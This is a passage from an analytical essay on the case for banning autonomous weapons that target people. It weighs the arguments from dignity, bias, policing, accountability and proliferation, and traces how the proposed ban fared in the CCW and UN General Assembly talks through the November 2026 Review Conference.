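The best reply to these critics is that a gunner decides on current information, while someone who releases a swarm for several hours adopts a rule for killing whoever later fits a description. This reply drops the idea that someone must consider every victim individually. According to Brehm's note, those who decide on an attack may spare someone who fits the description of a valid target, and they must keep exercising this discretion. They give it up in advance when they turn the decision into an algorithm.

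On this account, mines are in the same category as the swarm, which campaigners should be able to accept, since many of them worked to ban mines. A missile aimed at a barracks is in the same category as artillery, though barely if the intelligence is several days old. But the difference is one of degree, since a sentry gun used briefly and under supervision leaves nearly as much discretion as artillery does. The reply is a good reason to object to long, unsupervised attacks on people, but it does not show that every anti-personnel autonomous weapon violates dignity.

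### Mercy and refusal

The law already requires soldiers to accept a surrender, so mercy here means sparing someone they could lawfully kill. Zając considers this the only valid argument from dignity that does not reduce to another argument. He still thinks it is too weak to justify a ban, because sparing enemy soldiers can endanger one's own side. Near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant chose not to fire artillery at Confederate troops fleeing across a bridge. Over the following week those troops fought his men again, and Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

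Zając concludes that mercy by ordinary soldiers probably does more harm than good on average, provided their side is pursuing morally worthwhile goals. That condition matters a great deal for a treaty that would apply to every army, because in most wars at least one side's goals are not worthwhile, and nothing of value is lost when that side's soldiers spare people.

Human Rights Watch cites a retired US Army Ranger's research, which found that most men strongly resist killing. This is evidence of reluctance, but it doesn't measure how often soldiers show mercy. The survey of American troops in Iraq that Arkin cited is less favorable to soldiers.

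The possibility of refusal seems to me­an more than mercy in politics.

Soldiers can disobey an order they think is immoral, including an order to fire on their fellow citizens, but an autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile. Zając accepts that such complete obedience is a valid concern because it could help preserve authoritarian rule, though he considers this an argument about consequences, not dignity.

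The weapons might also change the people who use them. Adam Saxton, who doubts the usual argument from dignity, wrote in Lawfare that autonomy could lead to more killing if it makes soldiers feel less responsible for it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) calls a related danger "moral deskilling" and compares autonomous killing with the systematic violence of colonial wars and genocides. The comparison suggests that routine dulls moral judgement. This is plausible, but the comparison does not measure the effect, which can also occur in remote drone crews.

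### Bias in recognising people

Software trained mostly on some groups of people tends to make more mistakes about others. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial face-analysis systems, which misjudged the gender of light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The error rate for darker-skinned women was above 20% in one system and above 34% in the other two.

These figures are old and come from civilian products that guess gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. They show that large disparities can occur, but not that current weapons have them. The risk applies most directly to drones that search for a particular face. It applies less to heat sensors that detect the outline of a body, because skin colour has little effect on their readings.

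Human Rights Watch warns that software could also mistake a cane for a gun, or an unusual gait for a threat. It describes a researcher's test in which an AI model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Training the model on more data only increased its confidence in the mistake. Young men face a different risk, because a system trained on military records may learn to treat being male as a sign of being a combatant.

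The effect of a recognition error depends on what the software is for. Failing to recognise a wheelchair user as human would spare that person if the weapon fires at anyone it recognises as human, but could kill them if the software is supposed to stop the weapon firing when civilians are present.

Human operators are biased too. Brehm's note discusses "signature strikes", in which American drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men whose characteristics they associated with terrorism. Critics said the categories used to choose targets disadvantaged civilian men of military age. But an operator can notice a mistake and stop, whereas a mistake in a weapon's software is repeated in every copy.

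Fences and warnings make sentry guns easier to defend legally, but they could make this problem worse. Brehm argues that people inside a marked danger zone may have to show that they are not targets, although the law presumes they are civilians. A blind person may not see the warning sign, and a deaf person may not hear an order to stop.

Bias in recognition software is a reason to ban weapons that target people in particular, since missiles and radars have no race, gender or disability. But the bias is partly a technical problem, so it cannot justify a permanent ban by itself. Collecting more data about the people whom the software misrecognises may reduce the errors, but it would also mean more surveillance of them, which Human Rights Watch regards as a violation of the right to privacy.

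### Police and border forces

The campaign wants its treaty to cover policing and border control as well as war. Human rights law sets a much stricter standard for the use of force in those settings than applies in war. Police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort. The UN's 1990 principles allow officers to use firearms for a few purposes, such as defending someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They permit intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

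This standard is very hard to reconcile with a target profile. Although an army may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, police may not shoot anyone for belonging to a category. A profile could describe conduct instead, such as firing a rifle into a crowd, but it would also fit a police officer shooting back. The weapon also could not first try to talk to the person and calm the situation, as officers should.

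Protests would be even harder for autonomous weapons to assess. Human Rights Watch points out that peaceful demonstrators may push and shove, cover their faces, or carry gas masks and mock weapons. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use lethal, fully autonomous weapons against an assembly. The philosopher Peter Asaro says that a government might not even need to fire such weapons, because the threat alone could keep people at home.

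Most of this is a forecast. Human Rights Watch expects police to use autonomous weapons but documents no case of it, and the border guns that the ICRC knew of in 2021 still needed a person's authorisation to fire. But the legal argument does not depend on the forecast, and it is stronger than the equivalent argument about war, where some uses against people are probably lawful. It supports a ban on targeting people only if the treaty applies outside armed conflict, because a treaty limited to war would leave police use to general human rights law.

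### Accountability

Courts could convict someone who used an autonomous weapon to murder civilians, but it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing that nobody intended or foresaw. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch concludes that the doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly, because an operator may be unable to foresee what the weapon will do and cannot punish a machine. Victims would also struggle to sue the manufacturer. In the United States, the law largely protects defence contractors whose equipment met the government's specifications.

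This analysis makes the accountability gap look wider than it is by treating the weapon as a subordinate. A court could instead examine the user's decision to launch. A commander who releases a swarm in a town, knowing that it often strikes civilians, makes a blameworthy choice, although legal authorities differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The gap remains for users who reasonably relied on tests that turned out to be misleading. Conventional missiles also go astray without anyone being guilty, but investigators can usually trace a broken part more easily than an error in a trained model.

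The accountability problem is the same when the weapon targets objects. If a drone built to attack troop transports destroys a civilian bus, the victims' families will have just as much trouble finding someone to hold responsible. Accountability is therefore a reason to control all autonomous weapons, and the campaign treats it as one. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, says that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons systems, without limiting this to systems that target people.

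### Armed groups and criminals

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC warned, based on experience with other weapons, that armed groups might acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons and that criminals and terrorists might use them. The parts are also becoming easier to get. For example, the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried a small commercial computer.

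Any autonomous weapon could spread in this way, but a group that wants to massacre a crowd or kill an official would have more use for one that finds people than for one that finds radars. A weapon that finds people would also let a few attackers do what once took many willing gunmen. The concern therefore gives some extra support to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

A ban would help most by keeping such weapons out of state arsenals, from which non-state groups could steal or buy them, and by discouraging companies from developing them. It would do much less about weapons that these groups build themselves. Someone who can get a drone and software that recognizes vehicles may be able to retrain the software to recognize people, and a treaty that still allows armies to target vehicles autonomously would leave that technology available.

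## How the proposed ban fared in United Nations talks

Midway through the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A state can support a treaty without wanting it to prohibit weapons that target people. Neither of the UN forums working on the subject has adopted that prohibition.

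The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meet in Geneva and include the main military powers. They can add protocols, which bind the states that accept them, but they decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The General Assembly in New York decides by vote, and no state has a veto. Its resolutions on weapons do not bind governments, but it can convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

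### The drafts in Geneva

The CCW held its previous Review Conference in December 2021, seven months after the ICRC announced its position. Many governments hoped it would open treaty negotiations. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. The parties agreed only to continue the GGE's talks, with five-day sessions in March and July 2022, according to the United Nations (2022).

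Supporters of a treaty then wrote their own drafts. In 2023 Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and several other states submitted a draft protocol that relied mainly on the idea of meaningful human control. A paper from the State of Palestine that year proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people.

In November 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the elements could end up in a treaty or in voluntary guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, gathered governments' proposals into a rolling text and kept revising it.

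The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) would have prohibited the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL, the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacks on civilians. These provisions mostly restated existing law. The second provision came close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but nothing in the text matched the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel ones.

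At consultations in January 2026, observers asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Observers can speak at CCW meetings, but only the parties to the convention can make decisions.

### A limit that might have excluded people

The rolling text did contain a limit on targets that might have had a similar effect. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC cites the May and December 2025 versions and describes this limit as restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The December wording is looser. It lists restricting the use of these weapons to "military objects" among the measures that states "should" take.

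On a plain reading, either phrase would exclude people as targets. Under Additional Protocol I, an object's nature, location, purpose or use determines whether it is a military objective, and soldiers are not objects. An army allowed to use its autonomous drones only against tanks, radars and similar objects could not use them against infantry.

However, the December limit would have been a weak ban on targeting people. The word "should" creates no obligation, and the limit covered only use, so a state could have developed and stockpiled anti-personnel systems. Because the limit's stated purpose was to make harm to civilians and civilian objects less likely, a government could have argued that releasing a swarm against soldiers in an empty desert was consistent with it. A government could also have argued that the limit governed only which objects an army may attack, and left attacks on people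 to the ordinary rules, under which combatants are lawful targets.

The ICRC wanted an anti-personnel ban to protect people, in addition to the limit. When the chair's draft report of July 2026 included neither, the ICRC proposed adding them as separate clauses. It said that the two omissions "significantly undermine" the draft's effectiveness. But it also called the draft a strong enough basis for starting treaty negotiations, and urged governments to preserve what was already there.

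### What the September session adopted

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) began its final session on 31 August 2026. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that omitted a paragraph which, in its December version, had told states to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. In an automatic transcript of the meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), the chair explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

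The ICRC's anti-personnel clause had the same problem to a greater degree. It begins with the words "It is prohibited" and goes beyond existing law, while France and Portugal were reminding delegates that treaty negotiations had not begun. If delegates could not agree on how to phrase a rule about weapons that are already unlawful to use, they were unlikely to accept a new prohibition with a day and a half left.

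The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The chair listed the report's contents at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The chair said the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, and calls for control and human judgement to ensure compliance. It also includes measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

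Several governments regretted what the report left out. Brazil said that it no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, and did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Ireland was disappointed by the loss of references to ethics and to legal reviews of modified weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

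The ICRC told the same meeting that its proposed bans on unpredictable weapons and on anti-personnel weapons were both outstanding issues for future negotiations. It said that the ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support throughout the talks. No government that spoke at that session mentioned the anti-personnel ban, even when listing the report's shortcomings. This suggests that few of them regarded it as a priority, but it does not prove that they opposed it. Most of them were regretting the removal of provisions in earlier drafts, and the December and July drafts had not contained an anti-personnel ban.

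The new definition could also affect a future ban, because it distinguishes between targets that people have chosen and categories within which the weapon chooses. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the session's last afternoon that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular military formation. A weapon sent against such a group apparently falls outside the definition, while one that searches for any enemy soldier falls inside it. If a treaty adopted this definition, an army might escape the ban by naming a platoon as the target and letting drones find its members. The size of this loophole would depend on how precisely attackers must identify the group.

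### Support for a treaty without the clause

The number of states calling for negotiations rose quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, counts more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined the call. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, of which 70 were parties to the CCW and could take part in its decisions.

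None of these figures measures support for a ban on targeting people. The states that joined the call in March offered to negotiate from a draft without one. Some may want to add it, as the ICRC does, while others may want a treaty that only requires human control. The figures also come from campaigning organisations, although the broad picture is not in dispute. A Swissinfo report reposted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also says that nearly 100 countries favoured binding negotiations in November.

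### Votes and appeals in New York

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with large majorities each time.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 resolution (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

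In autumn 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to the ICRC. The most important change over these years was that the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, opposed the third.

The resolutions are mainly about process. The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one arranged consultations in New York. The 2025 one urged the CCW parties to finish their set of elements with a view to future negotiations. None of the three calls for a ban on targeting people, so a vote in favour shows only that a government wants the work to continue.

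In July 2024 Secretary-General Guterres published the views he had collected. His report summarises governments' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions", according to a cover page reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), which was written for a student simulation of the UN. The report therefore surveyed opinion without committing anyone. The ICRC again asked for its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons as part of the exercise, and Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 in his conclusions.

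He had first made that call in his July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, and he repeated it that October in a joint appeal with the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. In it they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that the world must not cross. This is the closest the head of the UN has come to endorsing the ICRC's clause, but the appeal has no legal force, and governments did not write the idea into their resolutions. No treaty talks had begun when the two leaders renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, this time asking governments to use the November Review Conference to start them.

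### The opponents' reasons

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It believes that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons have big advantages that could make their use less harmful. It accepts that humans must control them, but wants each state to decide how. It also insists on keeping talks on the subject within the CCW, and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive.

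The United States took a less absolute position. It praised the September report and said experts needed more time to work out how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons. It asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Varella reports that in March it had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

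Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It had particular reason to worry about the text's references to what states "must" do, since it has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not want to accept that treaty's rules indirectly. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and said that states face different security situations. India's objection to parallel sets of rules helps explain its 2023 vote in New York.

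Singapore, which also wants binding rules, argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed out. South Korea likewise wanted all the major states to take part in the process. Their absence would be a serious problem for any ban, though the mine ban has changed its members' behaviour without major powers joining.

Nobody at that meeting specifically defended weapons that target people. Governments that consider existing law sufficient do not need to, because their argument applies to every new prohibition. The clause has therefore met little direct opposition or debate in Geneva. That may suit governments that want such weapons, since they can block the clause without explaining why a machine should select a soldier to kill.

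### The November 2026 Review Conference

Russia started a dispute over the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Drawing on Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued in informal meetings to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

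Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. In September Britain had spoken only of finding a mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus on the report. France proposed a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany wanted an "international instrument" but did not ask for a binding protocol. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on these weapons, had asked in September for a mandate bold enough to make progress but balanced enough to attract wide support. Peru acknowledged that states disagreed about the legal form.

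Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 on the Saturday morning. Government experts will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. The decision does not describe the instrument as legally binding, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the resulting rules could be binding or optional. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted more, but a Brazilian diplomat said they gave way for fear of leaving with nothing.

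Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward and a mandate to begin drafting. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just elements of one, but the deal does not commit states that oppose a treaty to accepting one.

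Under the deal, the experts could put the anti-personnel clause into voluntary guidelines, which armies could ignore. To make it a binding prohibition, they would need the agreement of every party, including Russia.

### The Article 8 route

The convention allows negotiations to begin without consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol on weapons that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General then consults the other parties, and must convene a conference if a majority agrees. All states may attend, including those outside the CCW. Panama said in September that this option was worth exploring, and pointed to a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that mentions it.

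A majority of the 128 parties is 65. Human Rights Watch counted 70 in favour of negotiations, so there may be enough votes. But those governments had called for talks under a mandate that everyone accepted, and some would hesitate to force a conference on Russia and the United States.

A majority can convene such a conference, but may not be able to adopt a protocol there without consensus. Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. An opponent that attended could therefore argue that it still had a veto over the final text. The conference would give supporters a formal negotiation in which to propose the anti-personnel clause, but no assurance that the final text would include it.

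Supporters of the ban could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, or by asking the General Assembly to convene a conference that decides by vote. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned in September against moving the subject elsewhere, because separate processes could deepen divisions. A conference that voted could adopt the ban on targeting people over the objections of the military powers, but those powers would not have to join.
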